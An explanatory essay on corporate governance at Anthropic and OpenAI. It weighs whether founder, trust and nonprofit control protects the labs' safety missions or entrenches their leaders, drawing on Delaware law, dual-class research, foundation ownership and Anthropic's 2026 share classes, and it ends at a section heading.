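# Whether controlled private ownership protects AI labs' missions or entrenches their leaders

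## What controlled private ownership means

Controlled private ownership means that a chosen person or group holds the decisive vote in a company and only approved buyers can hold its shares. Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build the large AI models behind the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. Each has raised tens of billions of dollars without letting ordinary investors choose most of its directors. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the board, and the Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders, casts a narrow majority of the votes on general shareholder questions. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. For years both companies also decided who could own their shares.

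Defenders of controlled private ownership say it lets a lab put safety ahead of profit. Critics say it frees the lab's leaders from outside judgment and keeps the public uninformed. Until late 2026, it was hard to separate the effects of control from those of private ownership, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both controlled and privately held. On 19 November, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq with its control structure in place, while OpenAI stayed private.

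### Shares, boards and directors

A share gives its holder economic rights, which are a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. It usually carries a vote too. In the simplest case, every share has one vote and an equal portion of the profits, so whoever owns most of the company also controls it. Delaware law, which governs both labs, also lets a company issue several classes of shares on different terms. A holder's voting power, meaning the portion of all votes they can cast, may then be much larger or smaller than their portion of the profits. The capitalisation table, or cap table, records who owns which shares and on what terms.

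Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a company's board of directors, not its shareholders, manages the business or oversees those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation, or charter, provides otherwise. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its chief executive and other officers. Some major transactions need both board approval and shareholder consent, but business decisions generally belong to the board, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its corporate law. For an AI lab, those decisions would normally include when to release a model and how much computing power to give to safety research. An investor who dislikes a lab's release policy therefore has no direct vote on it, but may have a vote on who sits on the board.

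By default, holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, though a company that staggers its directors' terms can usually require cause. The charter may also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause, however many ordinary shares others own. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust uses this kind of right.

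A controller is a person or body that can decide shareholder votes or choose most of the board. A company can give these two powers to different people or bodies. According to Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO*, all holders of Anthropic's ordinary shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, and they do not choose most of the board.

### What the directors must balance

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are instead public benefit corporations, a form of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the charter.

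The statute sets no weights or order of priority for the interests that directors must balance. Under its safe harbour, a balancing decision satisfies a director's duties to the corporation and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose one board delays a profitable model for six months of further testing, while another reads the same test results and releases on schedule. If both boards were informed and had no conflict of interest, both have probably met the duty. Directors owe no separate duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance.

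A Delaware court tested this protection in July 2026. Under Delaware's *Revlon* rule, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. The case concerned MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their education. In 2025 its board let two lenders convert debt into shares, which would raise their combined stake from 25% to nearly 85% and heavily dilute everyone else. Other shareholders sued, arguing that a committee of directors had passed up alternatives worth more to them. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) reported that the court refused to apply the *Revlon* duty to a public benefit corporation and confirmed the strength of the safe harbour. The court left open whether a modified form of closer judicial review might apply to a sale of control.

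The decision helps defenders of insulated labs, since a board could now rely on it when turning down the highest bidder to protect its mission. But the court protected MPower's committee on the basis that it was disinterested, took independent advice and approved a financing deal, and MPower was hardly giving up money for its mission. The safe harbour protects the judgment of whoever sits on the board, so the choice of directors matters more.

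### How much the missions settle

In this debate, a lab's "mission" means its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, states the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity".

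Neither sentence specifies a pace of development, an acceptable level of risk or an amount to spend on safety. Anthropic's wording makes developing advanced AI part of the purpose, so directors could defend building quickly as serving the mission, provided they judged it responsible. OpenAI's describes an outcome but not how to reach it. A board could cite either text to justify delaying a model or releasing it before a less careful rival releases one.

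Such wording makes Anthropic's charter compatible with both of the courses that the company's recent statements suggest. In a message on the day of the listing, which the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems for as long as safety requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the October filing less generously, as meaning that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest of its proposed slowing of AI development only if the whole industry joins in.

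At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must also give its shareholders a more concrete statement of its objectives, the standards by which it measures progress, and the results. But the board sets those standards itself, and under the Delaware Code the company must publish the statement or have an outside body certify it only if its charter or bylaws say so. Anyone who claims that a lab has abandoned its mission will therefore usually need to point to something firmer than the mission sentence, such as a specific commitment that the company made and later changed.

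### Votes, holding and disclosure

Going public affects who votes, who may hold shares, and what the company must disclose, but a company can arrange each of these separately.

A private company can restrict who holds its shares through a transfer limit, a rule that shareholders may not sell or pledge shares without the company's consent. Staff then depend on the company for a chance to sell, typically in a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges with buyers it has approved. Once a company lists, anyone with a brokerage account can buy the shares that trade. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for retail investors, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Before selling shares to the public, a company must also file a prospectus that sets out its accounts, risks and control structure.

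None of this determines who holds the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, a listed company, through shares with extra votes, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) groups Anthropic's design with Meta's and that of the New York Times. A private company, in turn, can have no controlling owner. If an engineering firm had forty equal partners who admitted new partners only by agreement, its shares would be closed to outsiders, yet nobody would control it. A private company can also publish its accounts. Britain requires private limited companies to file accounts on a public register, though small ones may file less detail.

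The distinction matters because the critics' complaints have different remedies. A listing largely answers the complaint that the public is uninformed, even if voting control doesn't change, but it does little about the complaint that nobody can remove the leaders. Nasdaq even exempts listed companies that have a controller from some of its governance requirements. It treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect most of its board.

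### Where the two companies stood in December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the regulator, and the public version followed almost five months later. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Anthropic and some existing holders sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Reports of a total above $100 billion include a separate $26 billion private placement with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and other technology companies (Israel National News, *From record IPO to market surge*).

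Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $1.75 trillion at the first day's close of $97.17, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The public offering amounted to roughly a twentieth of the company at the offer price, so its buyers could not have outvoted the existing owners even if every share had carried one vote. By 1 December the valuation had slipped to about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

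OpenAI also filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June. It said then that a listing might take a while because some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff to expect a listing within a year. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told them it would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). The latest reports, of 1 December, put it in the first half of 2027. By then OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company had cut both figures since September because investors showed less interest than it expected.

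Altman had written to staff that progress on self-improving AI might change the world in surprising ways, and that there might be good reasons to be private while that happened. This reason for waiting resembles the general case for insulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* suggested a more ordinary motive, that Anthropic's growth figures looked stronger and OpenAI was still burning cash. Outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more, partly because OpenAI's prospectus remains confidential. Anthropic has published its third-quarter revenue of nearly $17 billion, but the public depends on press reports for OpenAI's most recent quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion.

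### The two claims and what would count as evidence

The argument for control is that it keeps a lab to its mission by insulating it from investor pressure. On this view, investors will at some point press for something the mission rules out, the controller will refuse, and the refusal will hold only because of the controller's special powers. Amodei promised this kind of resistance in his listing-day message: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

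The argument against control is that it entrenches leaders, meaning that nobody independent of them has the power to replace them, even if outsiders can see them performing badly or drifting from the mission. Anthropic partly concedes this. It warned investors that its structure could make it harder for shareholders to vote out directors, and that the special votes do not depend on their holders' economic stake, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Some companies limit the risk of entrenchment with a sunset provision, which ends special voting rights on a set date or after a set event.

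Controlled ownership can both protect a company's mission and entrench its leaders, because the same majority that defeats a shareholder proposal to cut safety research can defeat a later proposal to restore it. The controller's aims may also change while its votes do not. But if the body that chooses the directors is independent of the managers, a lab can be insulated from investor pressure and its leaders can still lose their jobs. Much therefore depends on whom each device restrains. Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation could in principle restrain managers as well as investors. The founders' votes at Anthropic are less likely to restrain management, because the founders include the chief executive and the president.

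Good evidence that control protects a lab's mission would be a case where safety cost the lab money, investors or potential buyers pushed for a cheaper option, and the controller's power decided the matter in favor of safety. An expensive safety decision alone is weaker evidence, because a company without a controller might make the same decision to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. Quiet shareholder meetings are weaker still, because investors who cannot win a vote have little reason to force one. If a lab dropped a safety commitment to keep up with competitors when no investor had the votes to make it do so, that would count against the claim, because control would have protected the lab from shareholder pressure but not from market pressure.

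It would be strong evidence of entrenchment if leaders kept their posts after a failure that would ordinarily end a career, or weakened a commitment over the objections of the body that is supposed to guard it. The lasting removal of a leader would be strong evidence against entrenchment. A formal power to remove leaders is not, because it may not work in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he was soon chief executive again.

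## The arguments for and against insulated control

Founders were keeping control of listed companies long before Anthropic and OpenAI existed, usually through dual-class stock, which gives their shares more votes than the shares the public can buy. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) traces the spread of dual-class stock to venture capital, which let founders grow their companies without selling control, and to the success of Google's listing in 2004. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

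Most research on controlled companies concerns founders who wanted to make money in their own way. Defenders of the AI labs expect more from control, because they want it to allow a company to turn down money.

### The case for protection

The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, presented it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as a way to help ensure that a company building immensely powerful technology develops it safely. The general argument behind such devices has four premises:

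1. Acting safely will sometimes cost a lab revenue.
2. Ordinary investors, if they had the votes, would resist that cost.
3. Controllers whom investors cannot remove would accept it.
4. Those controllers, and whoever succeeds them, will stay willing to accept it.

A sceptic of insulated control can argue that safety costs a lab little. Business customers want reliable models, so a careful lab may earn more than a careless one, and any competent board would then choose care without special shares. But some of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who are neither customers nor owners, and nobody pays the lab to spare them. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that a company often cannot separate the harm it does from the activity that earns it money, and that it may be cheaper not to burn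 coal than to clean the air afterwards. A lab that releases a dangerous model may be unable to undo the harm.

A harder problem is that shelving a profitable but risky project may achieve little, because a rival can take it up. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, expect this to happen unless such controls spread throughout the industry. The value of a delay therefore depends on the lab's lead. A lab a year ahead of its rivals can use the time for testing, while a lab level with several others would mostly lose customers.

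Investors may also be less hostile to safety than the argument implies. A catastrophe would hurt them too, and Fried and Reiter doubt that a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders would move against its trustees if humanity were really in danger. But Hart and Zingales explain why good intentions may not be enough. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 and a bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting offers $110. A shareholder with a millionth of the votes may hate pollution, but her choice will almost certainly not decide the bid, so she sells for the extra $10. If most shareholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though most of them wanted it to fail.

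Special voting rights can stop that bid, but the lab still has to persuade investors to fund it. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that because labs need so much cash, "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". Investors did not need votes to influence OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, when their lack of interest led it to cut its fundraising target. Insulation therefore protects a lab most when it already has the money it needs and least during a funding round.

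### Why a controller might accept the cost

The most developed defence of founder control is Goshen and Hamdani's *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, a 2016 article in the Yale Law Journal. Goshen and Hamdani think many founders want control to protect a plan whose value they cannot prove to outsiders, either because explaining it would help competitors or because they have little to show except conviction. When results disappoint, investors cannot tell whether the cause is bad luck, a slow plan or a poor founder, so they want the right to stop the project or dismiss the founder. Control lets the founder prevent both. Older theories held instead that controllers want power so that they can divert money to themselves, or that investors let them divert some as payment for watching over the managers.

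Goshen and Hamdani use Henry Ford as their example. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling at once, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and the investors eventually closed the company. Investors in his second company replaced him for the same reason. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. But the second company became Cadillac and succeeded without him. Goshen and Hamdani say the story shows how much founders value control, not that founders are always right.

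A lab that delays a model for testing while its investors ask for sales looks rather like Ford perfecting his car. The theory fits if the founders believe that safety will eventually be profitable, for instance because governments and large companies will buy only from a lab they trust. But Goshen and Hamdani assume that founder and investors both want the highest return and disagree only about how to get it. If the plan works, everyone gains in proportion to their shares. The theory expressly excludes benefits that only the founder enjoys, such as pride, fame or political power. It also doesn't cover safety measures that never become profitable, however much good they do for the world. Investors are then paying for the mission, and the founder's control can be defended only on the ground that they knew this when they bought their shares.

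Founders can also use their freedom to take more risk. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that a founder who is also chief executive may pursue a costly, fanciful vision that increases the founder's impact and exposes the company to excessive risk. In an AI lab, that vision might well be to build the most powerful system first. Because the founder has control, investors who objected to the expense would be unable to stop it.

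One answer is to give power to people with no financial stake, whom Fried and Reiter call guardians. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have let self-appointed guardians override investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little, because they depend on investors' money and on staff who hold shares, but Fried and Reiter worry equally that guardians will do too much.

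Fried and Reiter's main evidence is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a separate board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Most of the board's members would choose their own successors. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. Then in July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The board's decision hurt investors and led Unilever, in 2022, to give the Israeli company everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream indefinitely,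 which the board had wanted to stop.

This case is vivid, but it is limited evidence on its own. Many other things affect Unilever's share price, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss. A defender of guardians could also argue that the arrangement failed because it was incomplete, since Unilever kept control of operations and finance and used it to get around the board. Even so, the case shows that people with no financial interest and a sincere attachment to a mission can still serve it badly.

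Insulated control also depends on whether successors will stay willing to protect the mission. The first independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its board before the company was sold in 2000, and nobody then would have predicted what their successors did. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls choosing five trustees for such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A company can improve the odds with short terms and careful selection, but it cannot bind future guardians to a particular judgment without removing the discretion they were appointed to use.

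### The case that control entrenches

The critics' argument has three premises:

1. People who control a company without owning much of it have weaker reasons to run it well.
2. The threat of removal or takeover disciplines managers, and a controlled company lacks it.
3. A vague mission can excuse almost any decision.

A small economic stake weakens a controller's incentive to avoid decisions that hurt the company. Suppose a decision benefits the controller personally by an amount *B* and costs the company *C*, and the controller owns a fraction *a* of the economic rights. The controller bears only *aC* of the loss and comes out ahead whenever *B* is greater than *aC*. For each dollar the company loses, a controller who owns 40% must gain more than 40 cents to come out ahead, while one who owns 2% needs only more than two cents.

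Ordinary dual-class stock can produce stakes nearly that small. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, the founders have a majority of the votes as long as they own at least 9.1% of the company. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), the corporate law scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel found that share terms at dual-class companies often let a controller sell down to a small fraction of the equity without losing control. They argued that the costs to other shareholders grow as that fraction shrinks.

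Anthropic's founders are moving toward control with little ownership in an unusual way, by giving their equity away. By Lichtenberg's figures, they own roughly a tenth of the company between them, and each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake. If they keep the pledge and nothing else changes, they will own about 2% and still have a majority of the general vote.

Whether founders with small stakes should control a company depends on what they want. A founder who owns 2% bears only two cents of each dollar the company loses, whether the money is misused or given up for safety. The incentive argument therefore implies that controllers will be freer with profits, but it doesn't show what they will spend them on. Defenders of insulated control can reasonably say that this freedom is its purpose. But they must then rely on the founders' character, while other companies can rely partly on their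 founders having more of their own money at stake.

The premise about removal and takeover also supports both sides, because the threat of takeover discourages principled decisions as well as waste when they lower profits. A rival who thinks a company is badly run can normally buy enough shares to replace its managers, and fear of this keeps managers alert. Hart and Zingales argue that the same threat drives boards away from their principles, because a company that pollutes a little to raise its share price protects itself from a bidder who would pollute a lot.

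Controlled companies still face other kinds of discipline. Staff can leave, customers can switch to competitors, and lenders can refuse to lend. These pressures could hurt a lab that made bad models or ran out of money, but they would do much less to a lab that made excellent models, grew fast and quietly neglected its mission, which is the failure that insulation is supposed to prevent.

The charge of vagueness is hard to answer because the balancing duty lets the board set the weights. Fried and Reiter point out that a board could give profits only a fifth of the weight and still comply. Ordinary directors also have wide discretion, but others can judge them by the share price, and there is no similar measure for a mission.

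Boards with such discretion may simply follow their incentives. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Bebchuk and Tallarita argued that directors favour shareholders because investors appoint them and their pay often depends on the share price. Insulated control changes who appoints the directors, but if the company still pays them and its executives in shares, much of the incentive to favour shareholders remains.

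### What happened to value at dual-class companies

Several large studies have measured how companies perform when some shares carry more votes than others. *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, examined American companies with this dual-class structure from 1995 to 2002. Insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits, and this gap made it possible to estimate the effect of each separately. Companies were worth more when insiders had a larger claim on profits, and less when they had more votes.

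Founders who choose dual-class stock may differ from those who don't, and that difference could explain the lower value of their companies. Gompers and his colleagues therefore ran a second test using features that make dual-class stock more likely but should not otherwise affect a company's value, such as whether the company bore a person's name. The estimates were about the same size but less statistically certain. The correlation between extra votes and lower value is therefore well established, but the evidence that extra votes cause lower value is somewhat weaker.

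*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, used the same list to look for the mechanism. Where the gap between insiders' votes and their economic rights was wider, chief executives earned more and companies more often made acquisitions that destroyed shareholder value. Outside shareholders also put a lower value on these companies' cash, apparently because they expected managers to waste it. These results look like effects of the small-stake incentive. The founders' gap at Anthropic, 50.1% of the general vote against about a tenth of the equity, is already about twice the average in the Gompers study, though no one can infer from an average how seven particular people will behave.

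The value of insulated control seems to depend heavily on a company's age. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, using American data from 1980 to 2015. The dual-class companies had higher valuations when they went public, but the advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. The gap between controllers' votes and their equity tended to widen over the same period. This pattern broadly fits Goshen and Hamdani's theory, since a founder's private insight is worth most while outsiders cannot yet judge the plan.

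Ritter's more recent figures are more favorable to founders. Dual-class technology companies that have listed since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to Lichtenberg, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 points. But Cremers and his colleagues also found an advantage that lasted well beyond three years. Investors may also be more willing to let founders keep control when their businesses are strong, in which case the returns would reflect the quality of the businesses more than the effect of the founders' voting control.

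### Companies owned by foundations

Foundation-owned companies look closer to the labs, because the body in control has a purpose other than enriching its members. They are common in northern Europe and include Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies of this type with others and found that they borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often. The low turnover could reflect patience or entrenchment, but the longer survival suggests that any entrenchment did not put the companies out of business.

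Hansmann and Thomsen found in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) that companies did well when their foundations' directors kept some distance from the managers, and also when those directors thought of themselves as "virtual owners". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a Harvard Law Review chapter that discusses the study, argues that Anthropic's trustees, who serve one-year terms, may be distant enough from management but are unlikely to develop an owner's attachment.

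Fried and Reiter think Novo Nordisk offers little reassurance about the labs. Its foundation does good by making the company profitable, while OpenAI's nonprofit may have to sacrifice profits to carry out its mission. One of the foundation's four purposes is to give the company a stable basis, which it achieves just by keeping control. The others are to fund medical research, support hospital work on diabetes in Denmark, and support scientific, humanitarian and social causes, all of which need a steady flow of money from the company. The charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, with about 80% of the votes, likewise needs the company's dividends to support a school, and a trustee who sacrificed profits would breach a duty.

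The comparison does show that a self-appointing body can control a large company for generations without the company collapsing. It offers no evidence about how that body would act if its mission conflicted sharply with the company's profits, because at these companies the two mostly don't conflict.

### Why share value is a poor measure of a mission

Nearly all of this evidence measures success by what shareholders earn. Suppose a lab withholds a model that would have brought in $10 billion because its tests found a serious danger, and its shares fall. Judged by share value alone, the decision would look like a controller wasting investors' money even though it served the lab's mission, and the lab would seem better governed if it had dropped the test and released the model.

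A lab's share price does not show whether the lab has kept to its mission. Incompetence can lower the price of a lab that has abandoned its mission, and customers who value safe models may raise the price of one that has kept to it.

Some of the findings do apply to AI labs. If wide gaps between votes and ownership go with higher chief executive pay and bad acquisitions, that is a problem whatever the company's purpose, because money wasted this way serves neither investors nor humanity. The finding that these companies' investments add less to shareholder value is much weaker evidence about a lab, since some of a lab's spending isn't meant to earn a return. Directly testing a lab's fidelity to its mission would require records of costly safety decisions and who made them, and nobody has such data for more than a handful of companies.

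### The case for sunsets

*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) argues that founder control of dual-class companies should expire because it is most useful early and becomes more harmful with age. A founder may be the best person to lead a young company, but skills become outdated, markets change, and the founder may eventually pass control to an heir. Controllers still have little reason to give up their votes, because they bear only part of any loss in company value from keeping control but would lose all of its private benefits by giving it up.

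Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that special voting rights end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend them. The extension vote lets investors keep a founder who is still worth keeping, and gives the founder a reason to care about their opinion as the expiry date approaches.

This remedy is awkward for a mission-driven lab because, when the founders' votes expire, power normally passes to ordinary shareholders, whose influence the structure was meant to limit. A lab that expected to be more dangerous in fifteen years than today would lose that protection when it most needed it. And if the most important decisions come within the next few years, the controllers will have made them before a ten-year sunset takes effect.

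Other designs avoid some of these problems. Special votes could lapse after an event such as the founders' departure, as Anthropic's do once too few founders remain. They could pass to an independent body rather than to investors. Or that body could decide whether to extend them, based on whether the controller had kept specific commitments. Any of these designs would separate the decision about whether the present leaders should stay from the decision about whether the company should answer to the market. An ordinary sunset settles both at once, which suits a company whose only purpose is profit better than it suits a lab.

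### Does profit pressure wear these structures down?

Hart and Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time "amoral drift". One cause is a bidder like the one in their example, who plans to pollute. Another is boards' mistaken belief that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, which causes drift even when no bidder appears. The remedies they consider include charter provisions that commit the company to its principles, dual-class shares and boards that resemble those of charitable foundations. Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted some version of these.

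The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the labs defended themselves against the wrong people. Private AI companies had "superstakeholders" to fear rather than scattered public shareholders. These were people and companies that both owned a share of future profits and supplied something the lab could not do without. Staff supplied scarce skills. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computing power, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Voting rules cannot stop an engineer from resigning or a supplier from renegotiating.

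The chapter's main evidence is OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. The staff had a large financial interest in the outcome. A share sale soon afterwards valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and during the crisis outside investors were reportedly considering writing their stakes down to zero.

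The episode proves part of the thesis, that people without votes could defeat a board that had every formal power it needed. It doesn't show that they acted for money, since staff might also have trusted Altman more than the directors or thought the dismissal unfair. It is also unclear whether the board was defending safety. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly for the mission, but Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. The chapter calls its own account speculative.

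Staff can also push a lab toward its mission. Fried and Reiter note that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left OpenAI, several of them to start ventures that could compete with it. If enough of them had threatened to leave at once, they might have used the same leverage to protect the mission. Equity gives staff a reason to favour profit, but who a lab hires and what they believe may matter as much.

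Competitors also put pressure on labs, and neither special shares nor loyal staff can remove it. Fried and Reiter write that in February 2026 Anthropic relaxed its commitment to pause dangerous work because of its rivals' progress. No shareholder needed to demand the change. OpenAI's removal of its cap on investors' profits in 2025 looks more like the drift that Tallarita expected a company's need for cash to cause. But according to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI also tried to curb its guardians' power that year and found it difficult because two states regulate the nonprofit. Public law therefore provided at least part of the resistance to the pressure on OpenAI.

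There is good evidence that voting control does not protect a lab from other commercial pressures, but one boardroom crisis and a few changed policies do not establish the stronger claim that drift is probably inevitable. Anthropic's listing also makes it harder to treat shareholders as a nearly imaginary threat, as the chapter does. The company now has the kind of dispersed public shareholders Hart and Zingales had in mind, and unless special voting rights prevent it, they could eventually decide its future. The listing also lets staff, the chapter's main concern, sell their shares more easily, which may weaken the influence of future profits on them.

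The chapter considers two ways to weaken the pressure at its source. One is to give staff more shares when the company meets safety targets and fewer when it doesn't. But someone has to set and measure the targets, and research on executive pay has found that companies set environmental and social goals so low that executives nearly always meet them. According to the chapter, an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust would be more trustworthy than a board that might itself drift from the mission. Such awards also typically pay out after three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear.

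The other way is to pay staff and suppliers in cash raised through unusual kinds of debt. With one kind, the company need not repay investors if it meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting existing shareholders. Few investors may want to buy either. According to the chapter, this obstacle is especially serious for private companies, which, unlike listed ones, cannot raise money from ordinary people who might accept a lower return for a safer technology.

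## Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and its public shareholders can influence the company only as far as the rights attached to their shares allow. Anthropic set out the terms in its October filing, and the revised prospectus that Financial Express examined gives the same split of votes between the founders, the trust and everyone else. In the table, "general votes" are those open to all voting shareholders, such as votes on shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

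| Class | Holder | Votes on | Economic rights | Conversion or end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | General votes, one per share | Full | Does not convert |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most of the board | None | Outlasts Class F |
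| F | The Founder LLC | General votes, with 50.1% of the total | None | Ends once too few founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | Ends with Class F |

### The shares that investors hold

Class A is the stock that trades on the Nasdaq. Anthropic expects to pay no dividend in the foreseeable future, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, so for now holders can profit only by selling their shares. Class N stock has the same economic rights but no vote. The shares generally regain the vote when a Class N holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the restriction depends on who owns them.

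Most of those owners do business with Anthropic. The personal finance site Financer (2026), drawing on the final prospectus of 18 November, reported that Amazon would hold Class N stock equal to 14.6% of all Anthropic's shares. The private placement alongside the public offering added another 313 million Class N shares. According to Kahawatungu, Anthropic is also giving 5% of its shares to a charitable vehicle, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Mowshowitz explains that the fund's shares are Class N so that it will not vote, and so the founders cannot use it to add to their votes and nobody else can use it against them.

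Published figures imply that Class N makes up more than 40% of Anthropic's shares. According to Financial Express, each founder's roughly 240 million shares are 3.2% of Class A, which puts Class A at about 7.5 billion shares. Financer puts the total outstanding at 13.22 billion, leaving about 5.7 billion in Class N. If only Amazon's shares gained votes, Amazon would cast about a tenth of the general vote.

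Anthropic began taking money from large technology companies without giving them votes while it was a private company. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, and Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion in October 2023, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. TIME's 2024 article *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* raised the possibility that Anthropic's structure would be too weak to withstand pressure from such investors.

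Non-voting shares remove one source of that pressure, but they do not reduce the leverage that Amazon and Google have as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's computing capacity by 2036 and about $121 billion on Google's by 2033, according to Financer. Amazon and Google also depend on Anthropic, since few customers could replace orders of that size.

A private company can also lose control over who its large shareholders are. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021 and collapsed the following year, leaving a stake of roughly 8% with administrators who had to repay creditors and so would naturally prefer the highest bidder. They sold it to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

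Class N would only partly protect against a similar sale today. If Amazon sold its stake to an unrelated fund, the fund would generally receive voting Class A shares. Anthropic can tolerate this because the founders' special share would still outvote the fund. Once that share expires, however, every sale of Class N stock will give more votes to people Anthropic did not select.

### Votes for the trust and for employees

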